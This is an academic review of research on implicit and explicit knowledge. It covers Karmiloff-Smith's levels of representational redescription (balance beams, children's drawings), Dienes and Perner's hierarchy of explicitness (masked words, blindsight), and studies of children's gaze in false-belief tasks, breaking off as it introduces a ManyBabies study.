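Knowledge about balance may also divide less neatly than a list of levels suggests. Hofman and colleagues compared 779 people who took a paper test of the balance scale with 808 who played an online version with time limits, feedback and rewards. The paper answers fitted a small number of separate rules, but the online answers fitted best with a model that also allowed for the size of the difference between the two sides. The researchers were not testing redescription, but their results suggest that the form of a test can affect how much the same kind of knowledge looks like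 a set of distinct steps.

In *The effect of explaining another's actions on children's implicit theories of balance* (2000), Pine and Messer also tried to move children up the levels. An adult balanced one symmetrical and one asymmetrical beam in front of each child. Some children only watched, while others also tried to explain how each beam balanced. Half of those who only watched reached a higher level afterwards, compared with 70% of those who explained.

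This is good evidence that explaining helps, but a child's level depends partly on what she says, so practice in explaining could raise it without making her better at balancing. Pine and colleagues therefore also counted how many asymmetrical beams the children balanced before and after, and this number rose too. Some of the children who only watched gained a good deal, especially those who had expressed something different in their gestures than in their words.

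Butler also found that when the same children worked with the beams and with a balance scale, they tended to give explanations of the same level on both. Butler concluded that children carry knowledge from one task to another through what they can put into words. This fits Karmiloff-Smith's idea that the E3 code is common to different kinds of knowledge, although a child who talks well might explain both tasks at the same level for other reasons.

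Researchers have also applied the levels to reading and writing. *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* (van Schijndel, van Es and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Critten and colleagues on children's spelling as part of the support for the theory. Spelling is a useful addition because each attempt leaves a written record, and the experimenter can then ask the child why she chose those letters.

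### Whether success has to come first

Karmiloff-Smith held that stable success prompts children to recode what they know, but two of the children Spensley watched seemed to learn from failure. A boy aged four years and three months kept putting a block on the bar in the same place and letting it fall with a clunk. Then one time it fell with a softer sound, and he slowed down. He put the block too far towards its heavy end, saw it tip the other way, and then balanced it. With the next block he went back to his old habit and failed.

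A girl aged seven years and eleven months gained more from a similar accident. She spent three minutes and forty seconds on her first block and hardly moved it from the middle. Eventually she pushed it so far that the light end fell, and she then found where it balanced. She balanced each remaining block in under 18 seconds, although she still started almost every one at the middle.

Spensley suggested that surprise, which makes a child attend closely to what has just happened, might explain such changes better than success does. Observations of two children cannot establish this, and what a child learns in half an hour may differ from what she learns over several years. Karmiloff-Smith also accepted that children respond to feedback before they master a task and again in the third phase. But the girl had failed steadily before her approach changed, so children can make at least some advances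 without succeeding first.

Butler's beam study gives Karmiloff-Smith more support. Children tended to stay at one level for a while before they moved up, and some advances began with a better explanation, before the child balanced more beams. Butler took both findings as evidence for the process Karmiloff-Smith had proposed. But a child can stay at one level without succeeding, for example by putting every beam in the middle and failing with the same ones each time. The results fit the idea that children need a settled way of doing something before they can improve on it, whether or not it works.

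The best evidence that mastery matters comes from Butler's work on counting. Children who count a set must also learn that the last number they say is the size of the set. Butler taught some children the procedure and others the idea behind it. Children who had not yet reached the Implicit level, and so could not do the task reliably, gained from practising the procedure, while those at that level or above gained from learning the idea. If an explanation helps only once a child can do the task reliably, mastery matters at least for this kind of teaching. It may matter less when children have no teacher, or when they can pick up a rule such as "things balance in the middle" before they can do the task well.

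### Whether early routines are rigid

At level I a child should be able to run a routine only as a whole. Karmiloff-Smith tested this in 1990 by asking children between four and ten to draw a house, a man and an animal, and then to draw one of each that does not exist. Most children can draw a simple house or man by the age of four or five, and she assumed that they do it by running a fixed routine. To draw one that does not exist, they have to change something in that routine.

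Almost all the children managed to draw impossible figures, but in different ways. Four- to six-year-olds changed the shape of a part or of the whole figure, or left a part out. Eight- to ten-year-olds did these things too, but also moved parts around, added extra arms or heads, or borrowed parts from other things, such as wings for a house. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the younger children could not interrupt their drawing routine. She argued that when they left something out, they had simply stopped before the last step.

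She also asked eight five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, and seven of them could not. They could copy a picture of one, but only slowly and with great effort. The children had no such trouble with a house with wings, which Karmiloff-Smith attributed to their being able to add the wings after finishing the house. But Spensley pointed out that they could also have added a second head after finishing the man. Karmiloff-Smith had also worked mainly from finished drawings, which do not show the order in which a child drew the parts.

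Spensley therefore filmed 28 children, 16 of them aged four to six, while they drew several men. During one drawing she knocked over a jar of pens and asked the child to help pick them up. Every child she interrupted immediately resumed the drawing from where they had stopped. This alone proves little, since a person can pause and resume a routine without being able to change its parts.

Her other results are harder to reconcile with a fixed drawing routine. When she asked the children to draw a man with a beard, all but two drew the beard along with the face. When they drew a man that does not exist, 11 of the 16 younger children made their changes partway through the drawing. A fixed routine should also have kept the order of the parts the same, but only three of the 28 children, one of them in the younger group, used the same order every time for the parts they always included.

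These children may already have moved beyond level I. But Spensley tried the same tasks with eight children aged three and a half to almost five, and those who could reliably draw a recognisable man gave much the same results. One child said she could draw only women, because she could not draw short hair. It is also hard to tell when a child has mastered drawing. Many three-year-olds draw a head with two legs that anyone can recognise as a person, while none of Spensley's four- to six-year-olds consistently drew a neck.

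Young children could also make the changes that Karmiloff-Smith had seen only in older ones, if they were told what kind of change to make. Spensley asked 15 children aged four to six to draw a man with too many of something (such as two heads), a man with a part in the wrong place, and a man with part of an animal, and gave an example of each. Only one child failed any of these tasks. When asked for a man with too many of something, she drew two men, working on both at once instead of finishing one before starting the other. She had no trouble replacing a man's arms with wings.

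The children were slow because copying itself takes five-year-olds a long time, whether or not they have to change a routine in the middle. Ten five-year-olds took an average of 99.7 seconds to copy a man with two heads and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie, which they could have added at the end. Drawing an ordinary man from memory took them 65.5 seconds.

Karmiloff-Smith accepted Spensley's criticism and came to regard drawing as a difficult test case, because the marks on the paper show the child where to continue. She still believed that early routines in other areas have a fixed order. Her point about the marks explains why children could resume after the interruption, but not why they drew the parts in a different order each time. Zhi and colleagues, Barlow and colleagues, and Hollis and Low also reported that young children can interrupt a drawing when someone shows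 or tells them how. So the strict claim that an early routine runs only from beginning to end is wrong for drawing, though it may still hold for fast movements or speech, which leave no marks to guide the child.

Younger and older children do differ, however. In Spensley's study, too, only older children drawing a man that does not exist added extra parts without anyone suggesting it. She thought they might be better at planning, or able to keep more in mind at once. A child can change the shape of a head by thinking about the head alone, but to give a man a pig's trotters, the child has to think about the man and the pig together and find the matching place on each.

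van Schijndel and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in what Dutch children believe about unborn babies. They expected younger children to think that an early fetus is simply a smaller newborn, and older children to accept missing parts or quite different shapes. When 317 children chose among pictures, their answers about the body's shape were consistent and varied with school grade, but their answers about breathing and other functions did not form a consistent picture. In open interviews with 38 children, the answers were inconsistent and unrelated to grade. As with Spensley's drawings, children may have been able to consider a change when someone put it in front of them, but not to come up with it themselves.

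## "I know that this is a cat": explicit content, attitude and self

Karmiloff-Smith based her levels on what she saw children do, and later experiments left it unclear how many levels there are. Dienes and Perner instead divided a piece of knowledge into its parts and asked which parts a person can leave unrepresented and still have that knowledge.

Dienes and Perner wanted "implicit" to keep its everyday meaning. Someone who says that the present king of France is bald does not say that France has a king, but the remark commits the speaker to it. The king's existence is a supporting fact, which has to hold for the statement to have its normal meaning. They apply this idea to internal states. A supporting fact is implicit if no state has the function of indicating it, but the explicit part could not be knowledge without it.

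*The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, a later chapter by Dienes and Perner, uses the honeybee's dance as an example. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so the dance represents the direction explicitly. Nothing in the dance indicates that the target is nectar, so it represents the nectar only implicitly.

### What the content contains

In "I know that this is a cat", the content is "this is a cat". It contains a property, being a cat (F), and an individual, the animal in front of the speaker (b). Predication attributes F to b, giving Fb, "b is F". The content also has a time and a factual status: the animal is a cat now and in the real world, not last year or in a story.

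Dienes and Perner use a "naming game" from the philosopher Peter Strawson to show how much of this can stay implicit. A player sees one animal after another and calls out "cat" or "dog". From each call, a listener learns whether that particular animal is a cat or a dog. But the two words distinguish only kinds of animal, not individual animals, so the property is explicit while the individual and the predication are implicit. A device has the same sort of knowledge if it goes into one state when a cat is in front of its sensors and another when a dog is there.

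Pretend play shows why people need to mark whether a content is a fact, even though they normally take what they know to be true. Suppose a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. If she had a single store of beliefs and acted on everything in it, adding "this is a telephone" would badly confuse her. She could keep the pretence in a separate store and act on that one during play, but then she would not know that she was pretending. To know that, she has to hold "this is a telephone" among her beliefs, marked as not a fact. A marker for time similarly lets her keep what was true a minute ago apart from what is true now. Perner had earlier reviewed evidence that pretending and understanding change over time both emerge at about 18 months.

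### Why the higher parts need the lower ones

Dienes and Perner argue that these parts can become explicit only in roughly the order above. The naming game seems to contradict them. A player asked which of two animals is the cat can point left, which picks out an individual without stating the property. A player asked whether a particular animal is a cat can answer "it is", which expresses only the predication.

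But these answers are messages, and the player has to work them out first. To point to the cat or answer "it is", the player needs an internal state that differs between cats and other animals, so the property is explicit in the player even though neither answer mentions it. To tell whether an animal is a cat in reality or only in a story, a knower must be able to represent the property, the individual and the predication that links them. A person can therefore represent the property alone, the property with either the individual or the predication, all three together, or all three marked as a fact at a certain time.

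In *Individuals, properties, and the explicitness hierarchy*, Barber (1999) rejected the ordering altogether. In Barber's version of the game, one of several individuals is highlighted on each turn, and the player names it. The player distinguishes the individuals but has no state for "highlighted", so the individual is explicit and the property attributed to it is implicit.

In *Deconstructing RTK*, their reply to commentators, Perner and Dienes (1999) called this an intriguing counterexample. They answered that being highlighted is an unusual property because it concerns how the object affects the player, and that it can stay implicit because it is what draws the player's attention. They added that the player still has to represent some property explicitly to tell one individual from another. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the original claim. That claim was that representing an individual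 requires representing the very property attributed to it, while the reply requires only that some property be represented.

Westerberg and Marsolek (1999), in *Questioning explicit properties of implicit individuals in knowledge representation*, doubted the lowest level instead, arguing that the player must represent that "cat" applies to the animal shown. Perner and Dienes replied that a property can affect an answer just by coming to mind, and that the person may link it to an event only afterwards. They also pointed to evidence that the brain encodes visual properties separately before binding them to an object. An unbound property could therefore reach later stages of processing and influence behaviour.

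### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

According to Dienes and Perner, a representation of a cat (R in the table) becomes knowledge only when it meets four conditions. Each condition can hold without the knower representing that it holds. To make a condition explicit, the knower needs a further representation about R.

| Condition | What the knower represents when the condition is explicit |
|---|---|
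| The knower has a representation, R, of the fact | R is among the knower's representations |
| R is accurate | R matches the fact |
| The knower uses R as an accurate reflection of the world | The knower takes R to be accurate |
| R has a proper causal origin | R came from the fact through a generally reliable process, such as seeing |

The first of these further representations is a precondition for the others, since nobody can judge R accurate without representing R. The other three can be explicit independently of one another, because a thought can be true without anyone believing it, people can believe falsehoods, and even people with good eyesight occasionally see things wrongly.

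When all four are explicit, the system represents that there is knowledge of the cat, but not whose knowledge it is. Adding the self gives "I know that this is a cat", which Dienes and Perner call fully explicit. Other attitudes work similarly. Someone who represents "I guess that this is a cat" also represents having the thought, but as a guess rather than as knowledge.

Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that the four conditions conflate two philosophical accounts of knowledge. Perner and Dienes answered that the implicit-explicit distinction would still hold with a different list of conditions. That seems right, because the distinction requires only that a knower can meet some of the conditions for knowledge without representing them. Psychologists commonly drop the accuracy requirement anyway, so that a person can "know" Newton's laws even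 though they are not strictly true. Dropping it changes none of Dienes and Perner's conclusions.

An explicit attitude requires explicit content because a rational person must judge that this is a cat before concluding that she knows it. The commentators Bibby and Underwood gave the counterexample of a person who knows that a stranger has a name but doesn't know what it is. Perner and Dienes replied that this is explicit knowledge that there is a name, which differs from implicit knowledge of the name itself.

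The ordering applies only within a single representation. A person might represent "I know that there was something about a cat" and separately have the bare property "cat" active in her mind. The first representation is explicit about attitude and the second is explicit about almost nothing, but both are consistent with the ordering. The first is also not implicit knowledge that this animal is a cat.

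### What is implicit in "bachelor"

Facts can also be implicit in the structure of a concept, as "unmarried" is in "bachelor". An experiment by Roberts and MacLeod suggests that this happens with newly learned concepts. People learned to recognise members of a category such as "red triangles", then saw shapes without colour and had to say which could belong. Those who had learned with full attention picked out the triangles well, but those whose attention had been diverted did poorly, as if they represented the combination but not the shape alone.

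It is harder to say which facts a concept contains. Hampton (1999), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge*, pointed out that calling someone a bachelor also implies that he is not a vegetable and that his cells contain DNA. Perner and Dienes replied that they meant only facts essential to the word's meaning, which excludes DNA. They conceded that nobody had settled how to separate defining facts from the rest, and that they relied on linguistic intuition. The idea therefore works for "bachelor" and for categories an experimenter has defined, but gives less guidance for everyday concepts without agreed definitions.

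Homer and Ramsay (1999), in *Making implicit explicit*, argued that the framework hides differences in how knowledge becomes explicit. A person can notice that bachelors are unmarried just by reflecting, but a child who can balance blocks may need new concepts before she can say how she does it. Perner and Dienes replied that reflection does not always make even the structure of a concept explicit, as the people who learned with divided attention show.

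### One flashed word, several tests

The scheme is mainly useful in practice for predicting which tests a person will pass. A direct test refers to the event in question, as in "Which word did I just flash?". An indirect test does not mention the event, but the answer can show that the person retains something from it. The table illustrates four levels using the example of the word "butter", flashed briefly and then masked.

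| What the viewer represents | Names "butter" more often as a milk product | Guesses the flashed word above chance | Can judge whether any word appeared | Can sincerely state which word appeared | Can sincerely report seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property: "butter" | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Predication: the word on the screen being "butter" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Factuality and time: it is a fact that "butter" has just appeared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
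| Attitude and self: "I see that the word is butter" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Guessing counts as an indirect test, even though the question is direct, because the viewer can say whatever comes to mind. Experimenters cannot easily prevent guessing, since cooperative participants try to give the best answer they can. A correct reply to a direct question therefore does not show that the viewer represented anything as a fact.

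Small changes in the wording of a question should therefore matter. In 1983 Anthony Marcel reported that people could judge what a masked word meant or looked like even when it appeared too briefly for them to tell whether there had been a word at all. Other researchers only partly replicated this. Dienes and Perner suggest that some of them had asked a different question, such as which of four colour words had appeared, which a viewer can answer from the bare property. That is plausible for the colour words, but Dienes and Perner say the same of a study that asked "Was there a word or a blank?", which sounds very close to Marcel's own question. They also offered the explanation only after the results were known.

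Indirect tests have the opposite problem, because a person who clearly saw "butter" can also use it when listing milk products. One remedy is to tell people to avoid the word they saw. Debner and Jacoby (1994) flashed a word, then asked people to complete the beginning of a word with anything except the flashed one. People used the flashed word less often than they would have by chance after longer flashes, but more often after very short ones. On Dienes and Perner's account, a viewer with only the bare property has "butter" in mind but cannot recognise it as the word to avoid.

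The same steps apply to memory, with an added step in which a person represents how she came to know something. She may know only that "butter" was on a list she studied, or she may also represent that she knows this because she saw it there. Dienes and Perner use this difference to distinguish knowing that something happened from remembering it.

If the ordering is right, a person who passes a direct test should have everything an indirect test requires. Goshen-Gottstein objected that a patient with damage to the right occipital lobe, a region at the back of the brain that handles vision, did well on direct tests of memory for words and badly on indirect ones. Perner and Dienes replied that the damage had disrupted only the effects of seeing a word's visual form. The patient still benefited later from hearing a word or thinking about its meaning. The direct tests were about the word, while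 the indirect tests depended on how it had looked, so they drew on different facts. This answer fits the details of the case, but unless researchers say in advance which representation each test draws on, they can defend the ordering against any contrary result by attributing that result to a second representation.

### Speech, control and consciousness

Speech requires explicit predication because a speaker normally picks something out and then says something about it. Dienes and Perner argue that it also requires explicit factuality. People can usually trust what they see but not everything they hear, so they need a way to consider a statement without yet deciding whether it is true. This is a good reason to think listeners need explicit factuality, but it is less clear that a speaker reporting something simple needs it too.

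Voluntary control has a similar requirement. Three-year-olds who have learned to sort cards by colour keep doing so when the experimenter asks them to sort by shape, even though they can state the new rule. Sorting by colour has become the stronger habit, so a child who acts on the strongest habit will always sort by colour. To override it, she has to select an action by its content, which means representing the action and marking it as something she wants rather than something already true. In 1999 Dienes and Perner concluded that control requires explicit factuality and an explicit attitude, and that this is why people are conscious of what they do deliberately.

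Dienes and Perner later loosened this link. Their chapter on metacognition describes people under hypnosis who follow a suggestion to leave out the number four when they count. They say "three, five" while insisting that they are doing nothing odd. Leaving out a number means suppressing a strong habit, so it requires control by content, yet these people seem unaware of exercising that control. Dienes and Perner concluded that such control requires only explicit factuality. Perner had at first treated this possibility as a reason to rethink the framework. The hypnosis evidence supports their conclusion only if hypnotised people describe their experience accurately.

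Dienes and Perner base their account of consciousness on higher-order thought theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in that state. They find it inconceivable that someone could sincerely claim to be conscious of a banana being yellow and have no idea whether she saw it or heard about it. In 1999 they favoured Peter Carruthers's version of the theory, which requires only that the person could form the higher-order thought, but in the later chapter they adopt David Rosenthal's, which requires that the person actually have it.

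On either version, conscious knowledge corresponds to the top of the hierarchy. A person who represents something as a fact can often reach it in a short step, from "it is a fact that the banana is yellow" to "I know that the banana is yellow". Explicit factuality may therefore be enough for consciousness in practice. As Perner and Dienes acknowledge, knowledge that is explicit about facts but not about attitude is also hard to detect, because asking about it invites people to take that step.

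The theory also separates conscious seeing from guessing. For Rosenthal, a thought about seeing makes the seeing conscious only if it seems immediate. A viewer who thinks "butter comes to mind, so I must have seen it" has reached that thought by conscious inference, so she is conscious of guessing, not of seeing.

### A shifted dot and a blind field

Researchers can test the lower levels using vision, because people can act on what they see as well as talk about it. Bruce Bridgeman showed people a dot inside a rectangular frame. When the frame was off to one side, the dot appeared shifted the other way. After the display vanished, people either said which of five positions the dot had occupied or pointed to it. Everyone's spoken answers followed the illusion, but about half the people pointed accurately.

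Dienes and Perner explain the difference by what each response requires. Moving a hand to a target requires only a record of where things are, with no distinction between fact and non-fact. A spoken answer is a judgement about where the dot really was. Pointing can be either, since it is both a movement towards something and a way of telling someone where it is. They predicted that if people only had to touch the dot, nobody would follow the illusion. Bridgeman (1999) made the action even less like a statement by having people jab a lever, and everyone's jabs were accurate. This is the best perceptual evidence for the scheme, because Dienes and Perner had predicted how the half who pointed wrongly would respond.

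People still jabbed correctly after a delay of one second, but by two seconds the illusion had begun to affect them. This fits Dienes and Perner's argument that a system without markers for time can represent only the present. However, a short-lived memory for position would produce the same errors, regardless of what it left implicit.

Bridgeman also expected people to fall for the illusion again if they had to choose between two identical targets, because choosing seemed to require explicit knowledge. He read Dienes and Perner as predicting the same. But people jabbed the chosen target almost as accurately as a single one. Perner and Dienes offered two explanations. The system that guides the hand may represent predication after all, or the system behind conscious vision may simply direct that system to a region of space. In 1999 they had left open whether visually guided action makes predication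 explicit, and this experiment does not settle the question because its result fits both answers.

The other case is G.Y., a patient with blindsight. Marcel asked him to detect changes in illumination in the blind part of his visual field, and reported in 1993 that G.Y. did better when he responded at once than after two or eight seconds, better when he blinked than when he said "yes" or "no", and better when invited to guess than when told to give a firm judgement. People with normal sight showed the same advantage for blinking and guessing when the changes were almost too faint to see.

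When G.Y. guessed, he detected more of the real changes in the light and raised fewer false alarms. Being less cautious would not explain this, because he would then have said "yes" more often both when the light had changed and when it had not. Dienes and Perner argue that he had a state for "change in illumination" but nothing to mark it as a fact about the current trial. He therefore had no reason to use that state when making a firm judgement, but it could influence his guesses.

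The improvement in accuracy is evidence against a simple change in caution, but the advantage for blinking is harder to interpret. Dienes and Perner treat a blink as an action that states nothing, yet a person who blinks to indicate that the light has changed is also answering a question. They need a reason independent of the result to class the blink with lever-jabbing rather than speech.

### Translating Karmiloff-Smith's levels

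Dienes and Perner match their scheme to Karmiloff-Smith's levels. At level I, knowledge is embedded in a procedure and predication is implicit. At E1, predication is explicit, so different parts of the system can refer to the same thing, but factuality remains implicit. At E2/3, factuality is explicit, and often the source of the knowledge is too. Explicit factuality tends to make knowledge both conscious and verbalizable, which gives Dienes and Perner a reason to merge E2 and E3 besides the lack of evidence for separating them.

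The translation gives E1 a definite meaning, which Karmiloff-Smith's description lacked, and explains how knowledge could be explicit in one respect and still unconscious. It fits some of her evidence less well. A child who says "my yellow cars" and changes it to "the yellow cars" seems to have compared the two phrases. Dienes and Perner hold that checking a piece of procedural knowledge against alternatives requires explicit factuality, because the system has to entertain a result without accepting it. If the child's repair is such a check, it belongs at E2/3, although few children of that age can explain it. To keep it at E1, one would have to show that an automatic comparison is enough to produce the repair.

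The children who said that every beam balances in the middle raise another difficulty. Pine and Messer placed them at a verbal form of E1, but Dienes and Perner's translation puts them at E2/3, because a child who sincerely states the rule is treating it as a fact. This holds even though the rule is wrong and she cannot balance half the beams. Explicitness in Dienes and Perner's sense measures how much of a belief the child represents, whether or not the belief is true.

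They suggest that the lower levels may help explain why young children look at the correct place before they can answer a question correctly about another person's false belief.

### Skill, animals and the work of the implicit

Brinck (1999) argued in *Nonconceptual content and the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge* that skilled work fits neither category. A blacksmith, or an architect shaping a clay model, constantly judges how the work is going and decides what to do next. These judgements rely on nonconceptual content, which a person can experience without having the concepts to describe it. The blacksmith cannot put this content into words, so it does not seem explicit, but he can attend to it and deliberately improve, so it is not confined to a procedure either.

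Perner and Dienes replied that a person can predicate something without having a word or concept for it. An image can serve as the predicate, as when someone recognises a face she cannot fully describe. The blacksmith's knowledge can then be conscious and voluntary but hard to state. Their answer requires that nonconceptual content can be true or false of an object, which they admit philosophers dispute. Their answer also fits poorly with their translation, because conscious knowledge that a person cannot verbalise is what Karmiloff-Smith meant by E2. If craftsmen have such knowledge, there is a case for keeping E2 separate from E3.

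Carstairs-McCarthy (1999) thought that predication belongs to language, which would make the scheme of little use for studying apes. Perner and Dienes replied that predication requires only some link between a property and an individual, which an animal could have without grammar. Nichols and Uller raised a more specific problem: monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side could respond to the position of a light in their blind field but classed it as no light. If this means that monkeys represent whether they have seen something, and they cannot mark facts as facts, the ordering fails. Perner and Dienes replied that monkeys may be able to mark facts, or may only be distinguishing events that look shiny from events that do not. The experiment is consistent with both readings.

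Some commentators, including Jiménez and Cleeremans, objected that implicit knowledge cannot affect behaviour on this account, because no state inside the person corresponds to the implicit part. Perner and Dienes replied that even the most implicit knowledge has an explicit part that affects behaviour, as when the state for "cat" makes someone smile and the state for "lion" makes her run. The implicit part contributes through something outside the person, since a particular cat caused the state and that cat's presence makes smiling the right response. More explicit knowledge has more varied effects because it involves more internal distinctions.

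This answers the charge, but it limits how far researchers can study such knowledge by altering internal states. They could change what a person does by altering the state for "cat", but they would have no state to alter for "this one", because that part of the knowledge lies in the person's situation.

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *What's really doing the work here?*, objected that Dienes and Perner's account depends heavily on higher-order thought theory, which makes it less plausible to anyone who rejects that theory, as many do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, it is deeply controversial whether the felt quality of experience can be explained in functional terms at all. Dienes and Perner say they are concerned with a person's access to her own knowledge, not with how experience feels. In *Higher order thinking*, Perner and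 Dienes had earlier objected that O'Brien and Opie's own theory attributes consciousness to too many things, and suggested that adding higher-order thought theory would make it more plausible.

In their 1999 reply, Perner and Dienes said that higher-order thought theory supplies only the link between consciousness and an explicit attitude. They derived the links to direct tests, hypothetical reasoning and control from what each task requires a person to represent. Bridgeman's lever supports them, since the prediction about touching the dot depends on the difference between acting and stating, and would hold under any theory of consciousness. The claim that G.Y. or the viewer of "butter" lacks conscious knowledge depends much more on higher-order thought theory. Someone who thinks that a correct guess already shows conscious knowledge could accept every result and still reject that claim.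 Perner and Dienes regard this as close to a dispute about terminology, because both sides would agree that the person has knowledge she does not recognise as knowledge.

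## False belief and conservation: gaze and gesture before speech

People can often guess a word that flashed by too briefly for them to report it. Dienes and Perner think that three-year-olds know some things about other people in a similar way. Their main evidence comes from the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone can be mistaken. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Most children answer correctly from about age four. Younger children usually name the place where the object really is.

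### A correct look and a wrong answer

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner published a version of the task that recorded where children looked as well as what they answered. They acted out a story about a mouse called Sam, whose home had two exits with a box near each. Sam left his cheese in box A, and while he slept another mouse moved it to box B. When Sam woke up, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look for the cheese, giving the child time to glance towards one of the exits before the experimenter asked a direct question.

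The children were between 29 and 54 months old. Of those aged 35 months or more, 88% looked towards A, where Sam would mistakenly expect his cheese to be, while 77% of the younger children looked towards B. Correct answers came about a year later than correct looks, so many children aged about three looked towards A and then pointed to B when the experimenter asked where Sam would go.

The age at which children start to look at the correct place depends on the procedure. In a later study by Clements and colleagues, which used a slightly different procedure, 71% of children aged 43 to 47 months looked mainly at the original place, but only 26% of those aged 34 to 42 months did. Correct looking again emerged with age, but about eight months later than in the first study.

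Clements and Perner then had children move a welcome mat to the place where Sam was about to come out. Children who moved the mat spontaneously tended to put it at A. Those who needed prompting, and so acted after a delay, put it at B, in line with what children of this age say.

Dienes and Perner compare this to Bridgeman's experiment with the shifted dot, in which people's quick jabs were accurate but their delayed ones followed the illusion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Bridgeman imposed the delay, whereas some of the children here hesitated on their own. Those children may have been less sure about the story from the start, in which case the delay did not cause the error.

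### Betting on the answer

A three-year-old who looks toward the right place but names the wrong one might have noticed both possibilities and trusted the wrong one more. Asking her whether she is aware of what her eyes are doing wouldn't be useful, so Ruffman and colleagues (2001), in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, had children aged three to five bet counters on where a character would go. A child who was aware of the knowledge behind her look had reason to doubt her spoken answer and should have bet only modestly on it.

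The children bet very highly on the place they had named. They didn't simply bet everything every time, because in other conditions they bet less when they had even slight reason for doubt. Ruffman and colleagues concluded that the children were unaware of the knowledge their looks conveyed. Psychologists use confidence ratings for the same purpose with adults.

The bets are good evidence against the idea that the child's look expresses a hunch she knows she has. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* lists another possible explanation, that the child understands the character's belief but the wording of the question misleads her. The bets are less decisive against this explanation. If she takes "Where will he look?" to mean "Where should he look?", she will answer B and bet heavily on it, because B is the right answer to that question.

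### An expectation tied to no occasion

Dienes and Perner explain the look by what the child's expectation does not represent. By the age of three, a child has seen many people put something down, leave, and come back to the same spot. She could learn this pattern as a neural network does, by strengthening the links between features that occur together, without storing any single episode. Such a network also tends to fill in the missing part of a pattern, so when the child sees most of the sequence, its usual ending, "Sam at A", comes to mind.

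This expectation leaves predication implicit. The child has a type of event in mind but does not represent that Sam, on this occasion, will go to A. The expectation is enough to make her look towards A or to trigger an action she was already prepared to make, such as moving the mat. To answer a question, however, she has to refer to this particular trip and distinguish her prediction from what is already the case. If she hesitates and tries to check where Sam will come out, the expectation cannot help her, because it does not represent that he will come out anywhere.

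Dienes and Perner suggest that a correct answer comes from a theory of how people form beliefs and act on them. A child with such a theory understands that Sam would have gone to B if he had been awake to see the cheese move. This requires her to compare what happened with something that did not happen, so she needs to mark which of the two is a fact.

If children's looks depend on familiar patterns, they should become less accurate when the patterns conflict. In a story Perner, Leekam and Wimmer devised in 1987, a character puts an object in B and asks a friend to move it to A, but the friend forgets. The character will go to A. People often look for things where they told someone to put them, which is A here, but they also often look where they last put or saw them, which is B. Clements found that children looked at A less often in this story than in the usual one, but their answers hardly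 differed. The longer story may have been harder to follow, but that should have affected the answers too.

Clements, Rustin and McCallum tested the other half of the account by teaching children. Some heard explanations of why the character still believed the object was in A, while others repeatedly saw the character look for it there. Only the explanations changed children's answers. Dienes and Perner also predicted that observing the pattern would change where children looked more than what they answered, but they had no data on looks when they wrote. The study therefore supports their claim about answers but leaves open what children learn from repeated observation.

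If the look comes from learned patterns of behaviour and the answer from a theory of belief, a child who starts to answer correctly has learned something with a different content. She has not simply recoded what she already knew, which is the process Karmiloff-Smith's theory describes. In false belief, implicit knowledge would then come before explicit knowledge without turning into it.

### Belief, ignorance or a rule

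Other researchers credit the child with more understanding or less, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) sets out the range of views. Some hold that even infants understand beliefs as richly as adults do, and fail the spoken task only because choosing a response is too hard for them. Others think children follow a rule about behaviour, such as that people go where they last saw an object. On an intermediate view, infants "register" where someone last encountered an object, which lets them track the person's belief in simple cases but not when that belief depends on the person's other mental states.

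The behavioural-rule account is close to Dienes and Perner's proposal. The main difference is whether the result should be called implicit knowledge of belief. A child who follows the rule does not represent beliefs, so on a strict reading she has implicit knowledge of where people go, which happens to give the right prediction when someone is mistaken.

In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) investigated what children's looks depend on. They repeated a task by Garnham and Perner that measures both where children look and how they act towards a character, testing 81 children with an average age of 40 months. As in the original study, the children's looks and actions differed depending on whether the character had a true or a false belief. But the children mostly treated a character with a false belief like one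 who was ignorant.

So the effect was real at this age, but the children may have been tracking only what the character had seen. Their looks and actions were related to each other but largely unrelated to their performance on the standard spoken task. If the look were an early form of the understanding behind the answer, we would expect children who looked correctly to do better on the spoken task too.

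### Younger children and failed replications

The finding became more controversial when researchers extended it to infants. In *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (2007), Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds watching a film correctly anticipated what an actor with a false belief would do. The researchers did not ask the children any questions, so the result seemed to show that children understand belief well before the age of three.

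Some of the original researchers later worked on *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which tested 160 children of the same age and found no sign that they anticipated actions from beliefs. The children did not reliably anticipate the actor's movements even when no false belief was involved. Only 54% of those who remained after other exclusions looked to the correct side, which is close to chance. Because the film did not reliably make children look ahead, their gaze could not be used to tell what they expected. The study therefore removes the support for the original claim, but it does not show that two-year-olds lack the ability.

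It was one of many such failures. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that in 2018 Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of early belief understanding, 36 of which measured anticipatory looks. For every method, partial and failed replications together outnumbered successful ones.

The older finding has been replicated more consistently. According to *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, all seven studies that looked for correct anticipation just before the third birthday found it. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, because Clements and Perner also acted out their story in front of the child and prompted her to think about where Sam would go.

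### The bear and the mouse

ManyBabies, an international network of laboratories that jointly repeat important infant studies, set out to settle the matter with a new film and a simpler question. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether 521 children aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults look differently when a character knows something than when the character does not. They left false beliefs for later.

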